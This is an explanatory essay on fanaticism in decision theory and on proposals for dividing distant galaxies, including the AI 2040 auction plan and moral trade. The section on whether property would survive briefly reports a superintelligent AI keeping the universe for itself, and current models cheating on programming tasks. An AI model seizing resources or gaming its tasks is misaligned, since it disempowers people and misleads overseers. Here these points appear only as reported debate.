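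The paradox is less severe for galaxies than for years of life, because the devil soon runs out of stars. If he starts from one solar system and multiplies the prize by ten each time, he reaches all 10²² stars after 22 trades, with the chance of winning still at 97.8%. If he spreads the same increase over 10,000 trades, each prize is only 0.5% larger than the last. Refusing a 0.5% larger prize to avoid a 0.1% fall in probability is not obviously unreasonable. On a linear view, all 10,000 trades are still worth taking, but someone who rejects some of them doesn't have to be timid in the sense that causes trouble for a general theory.

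### Wilkinson's defence and the distant galaxies

Hayden Wilkinson has defended fanaticism without assuming that we should maximise expected value. In one argument, he assumes that multiplying all the amounts in a choice by ten never changes which option is better. Someone who rejects fanaticism thinks that, for some sure good, there is a probability so low that no prize at that probability is better. If scale doesn't matter, the same probability is too low for every sure good, even a single pleasant afternoon. There must then be a threshold between this probability and certainty. If the threshold were 0.001%, it could be worth giving up a whole galaxy for a prize at a chance just above it, but no prize at a chance just below it would be worth giving up one afternoon.

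Opponents of fanaticism must either accept this extreme sensitivity to probability or say that scale matters. People who think value levels off already say that scale matters, so the argument adds little for them.

Beckstead and Thomas's argument is harder to answer. It compares a big plan, which has a chance *p* of creating *N* happy lives, with a small plan, which has a chance *q* of creating *n* happy lives. The big plan is a trillion times as likely to succeed and would create a trillion times as many lives. A distant galaxy that neither plan can affect contains *n* happy lives if and only if the big plan would succeed.

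| Lives created or already there | Chance *p* | Chance *q* | Otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Big plan | N | 0 | 0 |
| Small plan | 0 | n | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | n | 0 | 0 |
| Big plan and distant galaxy | n + N | 0 | 0 |
| Small plan and distant galaxy | n | n | 0 |

If we consider only the lives we can create, the big plan is obviously better. But if we count everyone, the small plan gives *n* lives with a chance of *p* + *q*, and the big plan gives far more lives with a very slightly lower chance. If timidity is true, then for some numbers the big plan is not better, so the possibility of people in a galaxy we can't reach can change what we should do here. This would be a serious problem for anyone dividing up the near galaxies, because we know so little about the distant ones.

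This reasoning relies on a principle called separability, that the ranking of two plans doesn't depend on things neither plan affects. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) shows that if only the number of happy lives matters, separability can't hold in general. The proof uses lotteries based on the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Lottery W creates 2 lives if that happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W, but each prize is one life smaller, so they create 1, 3, 7 and so on. W is therefore better than both X and Y.

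Russell then links the lotteries with an extra coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the lotteries give the following outcomes, and if it lands tails, X and Y swap places.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Two copies of W | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X and Y each still give one life with probability 1/2, three with probability 1/4, and so on. Suppose that one lottery takes place near us and another in a distant galaxy. Separability implies that W in both places is better than X here and W there, which is better than X here and Y there. But X and Y together always produce the same number of lives as two copies of W, so W in both places can't be better or worse than X here and Y there.

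Two responses remain. We could restrict separability to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, which is all the argument for fanaticism needs. Russell doubts that we would have much reason to believe the restricted principle, since the intuition that unaffected things are irrelevant supports the general principle just as strongly. Or we could keep separability and deny that enough extra value in a distant galaxy can always make up for a loss here. For example, the value of each galaxy might have an upper limit, and the value of the universe might be the sum of the galaxies' values. Fanaticism would then be false, but we would have to decide where one region ends and the next begins, as people must when they value parcels of galaxies separately.

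### Research that changes nothing

Wilkinson's favourite argument is about ancient India. It relies on stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. Nearly all decision theorists agree that we should prefer the dominating gamble.

If fanaticism is false, some long shot is no better than some safe option. Russell explains that, given a few other assumptions, a certain kind of uncertainty about the distant past would make the long shot better. If we are unsure in the right way about how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley, the long shot together with their lives stochastically dominates the safe option together with their lives, so we should choose the long shot. But we know that if we learned exactly how well those people lived, we would go back to thinking the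 long shot no better, whatever we learned. Wilkinson thinks it absurd to hold a preference that we know we would drop if we learned more.

But Russell proves that fanaticism leads to the same absurdity. If fanaticism is true, we can build a lottery that is better than every one of its prizes. For any first prize, some second prize is good enough that a 1/2 chance of it is better than getting the first for certain, some third prize is good enough that a 1/4 chance of it is better than getting the second for certain, and so on. A lottery that offers all the later prizes with these chances is better than any single one of them, so its owner would trade whatever prize she won for a new ticket.

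If two such lotteries have separate draws and one has slightly better prizes, that one is better before the draw. But once we learn the better lottery's result, whatever it is, we would rather have the other lottery's undrawn ticket. So the principle Wilkinson uses against his opponents, together with stochastic dominance, implies that fanaticism is false.

A weaker version of the principle, which applies only when we could learn one of finitely many things, is consistent with fanaticism. Russell uses it to prove that at least one of positive and negative fanaticism must be true, if known facts about unaffected places are irrelevant and some further assumptions hold. The utility function −2^(−n), where n is the number of happy lives, illustrates why. It levels off as n grows, and a known number of extra lives elsewhere never changes how it ranks gambles. But if we count unhappy lives as negative,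 the function falls without limit, reaching about −1 million at a net total of 20 unhappy lives, so it avoids positive fanaticism but implies negative fanaticism.

Russell doesn't endorse either side. General principles count against fanaticism, but restricted versions of the same principles support it. Certainty about either side seems unjustified, since the arguments are only a few years old and each relies on cases with unlimited or infinite prizes.

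### A universe spent on research

A fanatic also has trouble with infinite prizes. If a tiny chance of some finite prize is better than any sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize is better still. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession. In one of their examples, people in the distant future have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that nobody can create infinite value. They must divide a vast stock of resources between building an excellent but finite utopia and looking for a way to create infinite value. If they are obsessed with infinity, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search. They will continue even as they grow more confident that it is hopeless, unless they become completely certain.

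For people today, the practical difference may be small, because a flourishing civilisation is probably the best route to a good finite future and to infinite value, if there is a route to it. But Beckstead and Thomas note that the reasons for acting would still be odd. The main benefit of preventing climate change, for example, would be a slightly higher chance that someone eventually discovers how to create infinite value.

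### Ignoring small probabilities

The oldest way to avoid all this is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a 1714 letter, and Bradley Monton, who has recently defended it, calls it Nicolausian discounting.

The simplest rule for ignoring small probabilities makes decisions depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose we ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.01%, and a ship has a 50% chance of reaching a certain galaxy, which is far above the threshold. If the ship is equally likely to arrive first at any of 10,000 stars there, and we list each arrival as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 0.005%, so we would ignore the whole mission.

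Tail discounting avoids this problem. It ranks each gamble's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small share of the probability at each end, except to break ties, so how finely we describe the outcomes no longer matters. But Beckstead and Thomas show that extreme timidity remains at the threshold below which a probability is ignored. Under tail discounting, creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability one trillionth of a percent below the threshold is no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it.

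Small risks also accumulate. If a civilisation ignores a one-in-10,000 chance of destruction every year, its chance of surviving for 100,000 years, roughly the time light takes to cross the Milky Way, is about 0.0045%. If it applied the same rule of ignoring small chances to the whole period at once, it would not ignore the danger, so the rule's implications depend on whether we make one long plan or many short ones.

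Tail discounting may not have the implications its supporters want in realistic cases. Tarsney points out that when we vote or try to prevent human extinction, a good outcome usually has a middling probability already, and we can raise it very slightly. Failure is rarely certain without our help. Petra Kosonen and others have made the same point about discounting. If the chance of extinction falls from 50% to slightly below 50%, both probabilities are large and only the difference between them is small. A tail discounter with a linear view will sacrifice exactly as much for that reduction as an ordinary maximiser of expected value.

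### Ceilings and risk aversion

If we maximise expected value, avoiding fanaticism is the same as putting a ceiling on value, because only an unlimited value function always has some prize large enough to make up for any small probability.

Ordinary dislike of risk is not enough to rule out these gambles. Lara Buchak's theory allows people to give low weight to unlikely good outcomes, for instance by squaring their probabilities. The 0.001% chance of 20 billion galaxies then counts as (10⁻⁵)² × 2×10¹⁰ = 2 galaxies, which is still better than one galaxy for certain, and a larger prize would make the gamble better still.

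A ceiling prevents this, whether we apply it to value itself or only to the utilities we use to compare gambles. But it also produces extreme caution once things are going well. Beckstead and Thomas give an example in which ten billion years of happy life come very close to the ceiling. Two options each depend on a coin toss. One gives ten billion years of happy life for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. The extra second of misery can outweigh all the extra happy years, even though neither outcome is improbable.

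A ceiling on value can also favour policies that are very unlikely to help. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report a long and happy past but can't rule out that an earlier generation faked the records to hide terrible suffering. One policy modestly benefits everyone alive if the records are true. A second benefits only a few people, and only if the records are false. If the records are true, the world is already so close to the ceiling that nothing anyone does adds much value. The second policy may therefore be better, even though it will almost certainly do nothing.

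Something similar happens with galaxies. Suppose *x* galaxies have a value of x/(x + 1), and the future will contain either 20 billion good galaxies or, with a probability of one in a million, none. We can either add one galaxy whatever happens or reduce the chance of ending up with none. The extra galaxy is worth almost nothing unless the rest are lost, so it is better to cut the risk by just over half, even though this changes the probability by only about one in two million. The same would be true if the original risk were one in a trillion. A ceiling on value rules out most long shots that start from a guaranteed good, but it doesn't limit how much we might give up for a tiny change in the odds.

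### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

Tarsney has also explored a much more permissive theory, on which stochastic dominance is the only rule for ranking gambles. If neither of two options dominates the other, rationality doesn't require us to prefer either. This seems to leave us free to refuse every long shot, since a safe option is always more likely to produce at least a modest good.

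But uncertainty about the rest of the universe reduces this freedom. Suppose we don't know how much value, measured in galaxies' worth, exists in places we can't affect. The amount may be negative, and each amount is 0.01% less probable than the one before as we move away from the most likely figure in either direction. We can add either one galaxy for certain or a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,054 galaxies. When we consider the whole universe, the gamble stochastically dominates the sure galaxy. The sure galaxy helps us reach a given total only if the rest of the universe falls short by exactly one galaxy. A winning gamble helps if the shortfall is anything from 1 to 1,054. Together, these shortfalls are more than a thousand times as probable as a shortfall of exactly one, which more than offsets the one-in-a-thousand chance of winning.

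The result depends on how uncertain we are. If each extra galaxy lowered the probability by 0.1% or more, no prize would be large enough to make a one-in-a-thousand gamble dominant. Gambles with longer odds need wider uncertainty to become dominant, so it is probably still permissible to reject the most extreme ones. This limit seems sensible, though it makes our decisions depend on beliefs about regions we will never observe. Russell calls the theory's rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted" because the theory also permits us to accept a fanatical gamble.

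### A thousand good trades and a certain loss

An opponent of fanaticism might want a firmer rule that also covers small changes in middling probabilities. On this rule, we should always prefer a large enough certain improvement to a small enough change in probability, however much is at stake. Tarsney calls this general anti-fanaticism and shows that it leads to circular preferences.

His argument works for any number of steps. The table shows a version with four equally likely states of the world, and each number is how many galaxies are used well.

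| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each move down the table gains one galaxy in three of the states and loses four in the other. Few people would accept a one-in-four risk for this, but we can make the risk as small as we like by adding states. With a thousand states, each move has a 99.9% chance of gaining one galaxy and a 0.1% chance of losing a thousand. If one galaxy is a large enough improvement for the anti-fanatic, and one in a thousand is a small enough probability, she should make every move, even though together they take her from a guaranteed 1,001 galaxies to a guaranteed 1,000.

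To escape, she would have to deny that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one, that outcomes can always be improved, or that preferences shouldn't go round in circles. Tarsney thinks the last is the easiest to deny, though doing so is still a serious drawback. The circle can at least be extremely long. If she ignores only differences in probability below 10⁻¹⁵, it has at least 10¹⁵ steps. He also describes a version of discounting that satisfies general anti-fanaticism and produces exactly these circles.

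The argument is strong, partly because it doesn't assume that value is unlimited or that we should maximise expected value. The affectable universe is also large enough for an example with a thousand states. But the argument refutes only a rule against trading certain gains for small changes in probability. It gives no reason to accept every such trade, so it doesn't prove fanaticism.

### Preferences with gaps

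Tarsney therefore recommends a middle position, permissivism. On this view, rationality doesn't require us to be fanatics or anti-fanatics. Our preferences may be incomplete, leaving some pairs of options unranked.

He describes someone whose only initial preference among options like those in the table is for A over E, because five galaxies are better than four. Each time she chooses, she adopts the choice as a preference and accepts whatever follows from it. If she takes B over A, then C over B and D over C, she is committed to ranking D at least as high as A, and so above E. She therefore refuses to trade D for E. She can act like an anti-fanatic for a long time without ending up with a guaranteed loss.

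This avoids the circle, but she stops at a rather strange point. In the version with a thousand states, she starts with 1,001 galaxies for certain and makes 999 moves, each an almost certain gain. She ends with 999 galaxies in 999 of the states and 2,000 in the last one. By repeatedly refusing to give up galaxies for small changes in probability, she has traded two galaxies for a 0.1% chance of nearly a thousand more. Tarsney says that going this far might be unreasonable but isn't obviously irrational.

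Her final choice also depends on the order of the offers. If someone had offered her B and D first, she might have taken B. The view explains why thoughtful people can disagree about long shots without either side being irrational, but for the same reason it often does not determine which plan for the galaxies is better.

### When moral theories disagree about the stakes

We can be unsure which moral theory is true, as well as what will happen. If we weight each theory by how likely we think it is, high-stakes theories tend to determine what we choose.

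An example is the choice between a trillion minds at a welfare of 100, which is better on the average view, and a quadrillion at a welfare of 1, which is better on the total view. To put the two views on a common scale, suppose that raising the welfare of ten billion people by one unit each matters equally on both. The trillion minds are then better by about 10¹² units on the average view, and the quadrillion are better by 9×10¹⁴ on the total view. Anyone who gives the total view a credence above 0.11%, and the average view the rest, should choose the quadrillion. If the same choice is made for each of 20 billion galaxies, the difference in averages stays the same but the difference in totals is 20 billion times larger, so a credence of one in 18 trillion in the total view is enough to favour the quadrillion.

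Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord have shown that this pattern is general. As populations grow, someone who maximises expected value across theories increasingly chooses what the total view or a critical-level view favours, even if she thinks those views are probably false.

Beckstead and Thomas give an argument that, unlike the example, doesn't depend on the scale. Suppose that every theory we take seriously ranks gambles by expected utility, that we do too, and that we follow the theories whenever they all agree. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that our utility function is a weighted sum of theirs, with every weight above zero. If even one theory puts no ceiling on value, our utility function has no ceiling either, however small that theory's weight, so even someone who is almost certain that value has a ceiling must be a fanatic.

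We can avoid this by following only the theory we find most likely, but then we may ignore a theory that has 49% of our credence. We can also scale the theories so that they agree on the gap in value between extinction and the best future, but Moorhouse and MacAskill rejected this method because of what it implies about astronomical discoveries. Some philosophers deny that there are any rules for acting under moral uncertainty. Beckstead and Thomas leave it open whether their result is a reason to accept fanaticism or a reason to stop averaging over theories. The second seems more natural, because if what happens to every galaxy can depend on a credence of one in 18 trillion, the method is far too sensitive to numbers that nobody can estimate.

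### Are the numbers right?

Some critics accept expected value but think enthusiasts for the long-term future get the probabilities or the stakes wrong. David Thorstad argues that the value of preventing extinction is much lower than it seems if the danger persists. Suppose that every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. We can then expect (1 − r)/r further centuries, which is 4 if the risk is 20% and 99 if it is 1%. In either case, removing this century's risk entirely adds the value of only one century, because the later risks remain.

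Persistent risk matters even more for distant galaxies. Even if the risk is only 0.1% per century, a civilisation has about one chance in 73 billion of lasting the 2.5 million years that light takes to reach Andromeda.

The usual reply is that the danger may not persist. A civilisation spread over many stars could survive a disaster at any one of them, and once the expansion of the universe has cut off groups of galaxies from each other, nothing that happens in one group can harm the rest. If we think there is a 10% chance that settling space makes extinction very unlikely, the expected value of surviving this century is still about a tenth of the astronomical figure. A 10% chance is not negligible, but if the true figure is one in a trillion, the reply relies on the same reasoning that makes Pascal's mugging troubling. We have no record of other civilisations from which to estimate this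 probability.

It may be equally hard to know what difference we can make. Tarsney notes in passing that history might be so sensitive to small changes that every choice has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost identical chance of preventing one. To estimate our effect, we would then have to detect a tiny difference between two large probabilities.

Doubts like these may also explain part of our resistance to fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that when we hear of a tiny chance of an enormous prize, we wonder whether the evidence is reliable or someone is tricking us, and we struggle to imagine the prize. In their imaginary cases, the probabilities are given, and perhaps the "reckless" choice would be reasonable there. If so, fanaticism would be easier to accept in theory, but we would still have good reason to distrust almost anyone who claims to have found a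 real case of it.

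## Who would control distant galaxies, and on what terms

People who disagree about population ethics or about gambling on long shots wouldn't have to settle their disagreement if each of them took some galaxies and used them as they pleased. But they would first have to agree on who gets what. Societies already have norms for this: the first to arrive keeps what she finds, everyone gets the same, the highest bidder wins, the deserving get more, or nobody may own the thing. These norms work tolerably well for fishing grounds and inheritances, but applying any of them across billions of light years requires further decisions that the norm doesn't cover.

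### First possession and common heritage

First possession, the rule that an unowned thing belongs to whoever takes it first, would favour the United States in the near term. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), a podcast episode, discusses why SpaceX could give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity once the Starship rocket is flying, and how an early lead might help the United States industrialise the solar system.

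But a group that leads in rockets can still be overtaken on the way to a distant galaxy. Over a billion light years, ignoring the expansion of space, a ship at 99.9% of light speed beats a ship at 99% even if it leaves 9 million years later. The faster ship needs about 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram. The rule therefore rewards whoever uses the most energy for speed. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay on keeping order between the stars, warns that such a race could use up much of what the racers want and favour settlers who care only about acquiring more, but adds that nobody knows whether a civilisation could turn most of a star's energy into speed quickly enough for the waste to be large.

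The norm also leaves unclear what counts as taking a galaxy. A hunter who kills a deer has plainly taken it, but a probe that lands on an asteroid orbiting one of a galaxy's hundred billion stars may have taken the asteroid, the star or the whole galaxy.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nations to appropriate space "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". According to Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, people now dispute whether the ban also covers private owners and resources already extracted. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) contrasts the legal description of space as "the province of all mankind" with SpaceX's dominance in orbit.

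Even on the strictest reading, the treaty only limits who may own a galaxy. If humanity holds the galaxies in common, it still has to choose whether to fill them with a trillion minds, a quadrillion, or none. Governments usually manage common property by issuing licences they can withdraw. If they withdraw the licence of a settlement a billion light years away, the news will take at least a billion years to reach the settlers.

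### Equal shares

Equal shares would give everyone about two and a half galaxies. This is appealing because nobody made the galaxies, so nobody seems to have a better claim to them than anyone else. But dividing them equally requires deciding who gets a share and what unit to measure shares in.

If the list of claimants stays open, someone could run 8 billion copies of herself and be entitled to half of everything. A rule that treats all copies as one person would prevent this, but she could still raise or design 8 billion offspring who share her aims. If the list closes today, everyone born later gets nothing except what others give them.

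Allocating the universe by number of galaxies causes trouble because galaxies differ in size and, more importantly, in distance. Andromeda is close, but a ship bound for the edge of the affectable universe may take tens of billions of years to arrive, and nothing it sends back will ever reach home. Someone who hopes for visits and news will consider Andromeda far more valuable than a galaxy near the edge, while someone who only wants as many happy minds as possible may not care which one she gets. One standard way to treat people equally despite these differences is to give everyone the same budget and let them bid, so that nobody would rather have another person's share at the same price.

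### What a galaxy might cost

If people bid with the wealth they have now, the division would be very unequal. *If the stars were given out today* calculates each group's share in proportion to its wealth. In this table, a galaxy means 100 billion stars.

| Net worth | Share of population | Galaxies per person, if people divide the affectable universe | Stars per person, if people divide only the Milky Way |
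| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under $10,000 | 39.5% | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 6 | 30 |
| Over $1 million | 1.5% | 79 | 400 |
| Over $50 billion | 26 people | about 5 million | about 24.5 million |

If civilisation spreads across the affectable universe, each person in the poorest group would have 0.03 of a galaxy, or 3 billion stars, and would be very well off in absolute terms. If civilisation never leaves the Milky Way, every six people in that group would have to share one star.

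A rough estimate from early 2026 puts the price of an average galaxy between $250 and $25,000, in money invested in the stock market today. The upper figure is all the world's assets, about $500 trillion, divided by 20 billion galaxies. Counting only the $260 trillion of investable assets gives $13,000. Both are budget limits, because buyers can't pay more than they own.

The lower figure is based on all the galaxies together selling for 1% of world assets. The reasoning is that if they sold for less, whoever held power a thousand years later would call the auction manifestly unfair and reverse the sales or shoot down the owners' probes. This political forecast doesn't quite establish a minimum price, because buyers who expect a later government to cancel the sales will offer less, perhaps only $10 per galaxy. The argument does give some reason to think that sales at that price wouldn't last.

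The estimate also assumes that ordinary people can invest in assets that grow as fast as the average. If they can't, the very rich or AI systems may end up owning nearly all the galaxies, and few people will own even one.

At these prices, a millionth of the affectable universe, or 20,000 galaxies, costs between $5 million and $500 million. Someone with a linear view would call that absurdly cheap, but someone who wants a traditional life on Earth might not pay $250 for them. The market price depends on how much money each of these people has and how patient they are, and neither is a good measure of how much the galaxies matter.

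### An auction with rules

The most detailed recent plan for dividing space is in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group known for its AI forecasts. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the project, the team moved the space plan to an epilogue and a supplement because they feared that discussing which auction to use for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

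Under the plan, as critics and commenters describe it, everyone receives tickets worth, on average, a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or about two galaxies. Holders can sell their tickets, perhaps after a waiting period. One version sets aside 10% of the resources for people who have behaved altruistically. Another releases 10% of the resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on.

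The share for altruists is based on desert, the idea that people should get what their conduct merits. Ten per cent of the affectable universe is 2 billion galaxies. If a million people qualified, they would get 2,000 each on top of an ordinary share of 2.25. If a hundred million qualified, they would get 20 each. People have a rough sense of what a good deed merits when the rewards are thanks, medals or promotions, but it doesn't help them decide whether a lifetime of kindness merits 20 galaxies or 2,000. Critics add that people would learn to imitate whatever signs of altruism the judges measured. They also doubt that the prospect of a prize would stop anyone who fears being left behind from grabbing wealth. Part of this worry apparently also underlies the plan, which is defended on the grounds that people who expect a division according to bargaining power will spend the most dangerous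 years of AI development competing for advantage.

Releasing the resources in stages loses very little at first. Waiting a thousand years puts about 3,000 of 20 billion galaxies out of reach. But if each wait is ten times as long as the one before, the last tenth comes up for allocation after ten billion years, when most of the galaxies reachable today will probably be out of reach. One critic suggests allocating them by distance instead, in shells 1,000 light years thick, with a new competition or civic process for each. The first shell would contain well under a thousandth of the Milky Way and the last about 3,600 galaxies, so nearly everything would be left to later generations. They could correct earlier mistakes, but they could also fill the electorate with copies of themselves before each round.

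It isn't clear how many people would sell. In the *AI 2040* discussion on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, a commenter doubted that there would be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority, even if most people cared only mildly about their galaxies. That would hold if, for example, every holder wanted $1 million a galaxy, because today's entire $500 trillion would then buy only 2.5% of the total.

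Critics who expect the opposite cite Russia after the Soviet Union, where the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy. The comparison is weakened by the fact that Russians sold partly because they needed the money, whereas in the scenario everyone already receives a dividend worth $1.6 million a year by 2035. People might still sell because they don't expect to use a galaxy, or because they want one of the few things that stay scarce, such as a house on a particular beach.

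### Unequal wealth and unequal lifespans

The harshest criticism of the plan is that it makes inequality permanent. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and digital minds need energy to go on living. One critic argues that the owner of one galaxy would live about a thousandth as long as the owner of a thousand, because of how wealth happened to be distributed in the decade when advanced AI arrived. Extra years may keep adding to a life well after a bigger mansion has stopped adding much.

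The Milky Way's starlight could power about 2×10³⁶ brains. If the owner of one such galaxy could collect its light for 10 billion years and save all of it for a single mind, she would have enough energy for about 2×10⁴⁶ years of thought. A neighbour with 1,000 times as much energy would have enough for 2×10⁴⁹ years. If every year is worth as much as the last, the gap between them is worth 999 times as much as everything she has. If a life instead gains nearly all its possible value in its first trillion years, the gap isn't worth correcting. Most of us think it unfair that poor people die younger, but we formed that judgment about gaps of ten or twenty years, so it doesn't settle which of these views is right.

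The criticism is much stronger if civilisation stays in the Milky Way and the poor get a sixth of a star each. Inequality is also a worry regardless of how long people live, because property brings power, and people who own far more than everyone else can get the laws changed in their favour or take the rest.

One remedy is to make the shares inalienable, so that nobody can sell them, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. United States law already prevents people from selling their organs, signing away their Social Security benefits or selling themselves into slavery. The critic who proposes this remedy accepts that it blocks some exchanges that would benefit both sides, but thinks nearly everyone would find a use for their share.

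A ban on transfers may do more harm than it first appears to. Some people want very little from distant galaxies and a great deal from their own neighbourhood, and others want the reverse. The ban stops them from swapping, and these swaps are among the most valuable exchanges anyone has proposed.

### Whether property would survive

Simon Lermen, in *On Owning Galaxies*, rejects the whole discussion. He attributes to Dwarkesh Patel, Leopold Aschenbrenner and others the view that people will soon be able to trade their OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies, which he thinks shows a "huge lack of imagination for the future". A superintelligent AI could keep the universe and use it however it preferred, and doubters like him see little reason to expect it to hand everything over just because some humans hold certificates.

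People who still think planning for property is worthwhile agree that ownership certificates won't matter if AI systems take over. But they point out that AI companies already write rules of conduct for their models, which include obeying the law. Developers might manage to make much more capable systems follow such rules, and changing the rules might require the agreement of boards, shareholders and governments. In that case, they argue, today's laws might continue, because the people in charge would profit from them and nobody would have time to replace them. Sceptics answer that current models don't follow their rules reliably (for instance, they cheat on programming tasks), and that a company could use its AI to serve its own interests against everyone else's.

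Shares might also lose their value even if the law stayed intact. Capital earns a return today because production needs it. If a small machine with the right instructions could build anything, owners of old factories and shares would have little to bargain with, and their portion of the total could shrink to almost nothing.

Lermen has identified a real weakness, but it isn't limited to plans that favour the rich. An equal share is also a property right, and a ban on ownership also needs somebody to stop any company that ignores it. All of these norms depend on a power that is willing and able to enforce them.

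### Trading near galaxies for distant ones

If everyone came to agree about what is valuable, it would matter much less who owned what. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that we shouldn't count on such agreement. If there are moral facts, they may seem so strange that people who learn them won't want to act on them. If there are none, we have little reason to expect people who start with different values and reflect in different ways to reach the same conclusions. Even two utilitarians who care only about pleasure could disagree about which of countless possible experiences is best. People do agree now about the value of health and wealth, but these help with almost any aim, and that agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of both.

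The essay presents moral trade as more promising. This is an exchange between parties with different values that leaves each better off by its own values. Suppose one party would get 99% of what it wants from controlling the Milky Way and the last 1% from controlling the other galaxies. A second party has a linear view. Each party starts with half of every galaxy.

| Arrangement | Home party gets | Linear party gets |
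| --- | --- | --- |
| Each controls half of every galaxy | 50% | 50% |
| Home party takes the Milky Way, linear party takes the rest | 99% | 99.999999995% |

Forethought describes a division in which one group builds a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and utilitarians take everything else. The division works because people with some moral views need few resources to get what they want, while others always want more. Arguments like these helped persuade MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from under 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%.

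*Stratified Utopia*, an online essay, extends the idea to the whole cosmos. It assigns the region around Earth to "mundane" values, such as raising children or going to parties, and the distant galaxies to "exotic" values, such as maximising total well-being, with stranger uses further out. A footnote describes the bargaining numerically, with *n* as the share of nearby resources that goes to exotic values and *d* as their share of distant resources.

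- Mundane values get 100(1 − *n*) + (1 − *d*).
- Exotic values get *n* + 100*d*.

With an equal split of everything, mundane and exotic values both get 50.5. If mundane values get everything nearby and exotic values get everything far away, both get 100. The second division is the solution under Nash bargaining, a standard rule that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would have without a deal. Here that product is 49.5 × 49.5.

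The result depends on starting from an equal split. If exotic values begin with 99% of everything, they start at 99.99 and would gain only 0.01 from the same exchange. Nash bargaining then gives them all the distant resources and about 49% of the nearby ones. Mundane values still rise from about 1 without a deal to 51, but they no longer get nearly everything they want. Trade therefore doesn't remove the need to decide who owns what at the start.

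*Stratified Utopia* gives such an outcome only about a 5% chance. This comes from multiplying four guesses:

- 75% that resources go to whichever values want them most
- 50% that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence
- 45% that they still want different things when the division happens
- 30% that the arrangement lasts

A commenter objected that the essay starts from an attractive future and then looks for reasons to expect it. The commenter also said that a real war over values would probably end with one winner. The author accepted the first point as fair.

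The plan would also disadvantage the people near Earth. The essay proposes firewalls that keep them from learning about the outer regions, in case cosmic projects make ordinary life feel trivial. But by most measures of welfare, their lives would be worse than the lives of people further out, and they wouldn't know it. To make up for this, the essay suggests offering people a place in the outer regions when they die, if they would want one on reflection. This may be kind, but the people near Earth couldn't check whether the other side was keeping an agreement they didn't know existed.

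### Rivals, vetoes and threats

Moral trade achieves little when both parties want the same galaxies. Suppose two linear parties have 10 billion galaxies each, and one wants bliss while the other wants wisdom. If each uses its galaxies only for its own goal, it gets half the value it could get from all 20 billion. They could instead fill every galaxy with beings who are both blissful and wise, but both gain only if each party considers such a galaxy more than half as good as a specialised one. Forethought doubts that two linear views would often find such a compromise, since the most efficient arrangement of matter for one purpose is probably useless for the other. Parties with similar values may have less to trade than parties with different ones. For example, two people who want the cosmos to worship different gods can offer each other nothing, but either could trade with an environmentalist.

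This problem may grow as people get richer. Someone with enough for every ordinary purpose will spend the rest on whatever she doesn't tire of, which could be charity, more years of life, more copies of herself, or more galaxies than her rival has. Great wealth hasn't made people especially generous so far. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth might earn. If people who would now be content with one galaxy come to want many more, the easy trades will disappear.

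Some values also concern what happens *anywhere*. A person who thinks that wild nature is full of terrible suffering and one who thinks that life managed by AI is a kind of torture can't both be satisfied by moving further apart. *Stratified Utopia* replies to an example of this sort in its comments that such people are rare, and that those who worry about suffering in nature mostly care about large quantities of it, so they would give up Earth to influence distant galaxies. It has no good answer for someone who can't accept any suffering on Earth, and it adds that holy sites raise the same difficulty, since two religions can want incompatible buildings on one hill in Jerusalem.

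A short list of universal prohibitions might deal with the worst cases. *AI 2040* would forbid slavery and torture everywhere. Readers in the forum discussion objected that nobody can yet define these for digital minds, because we don't know exactly which experiences are unpleasant. A co-author replied that AI systems may by then be good enough at philosophy to settle nearly all such problems, but agreed that making them that good could be very hard and might not happen by default.

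Longer lists of banned uses risk letting a majority block what matters most to a minority. Suppose 90% of people mildly dislike some use of distant galaxies that the other 10% value above everything else. In a vote, the majority would ban it for almost no benefit, and the minority would lose almost everything. If the groups could trade instead, the minority could pay the majority to allow it.

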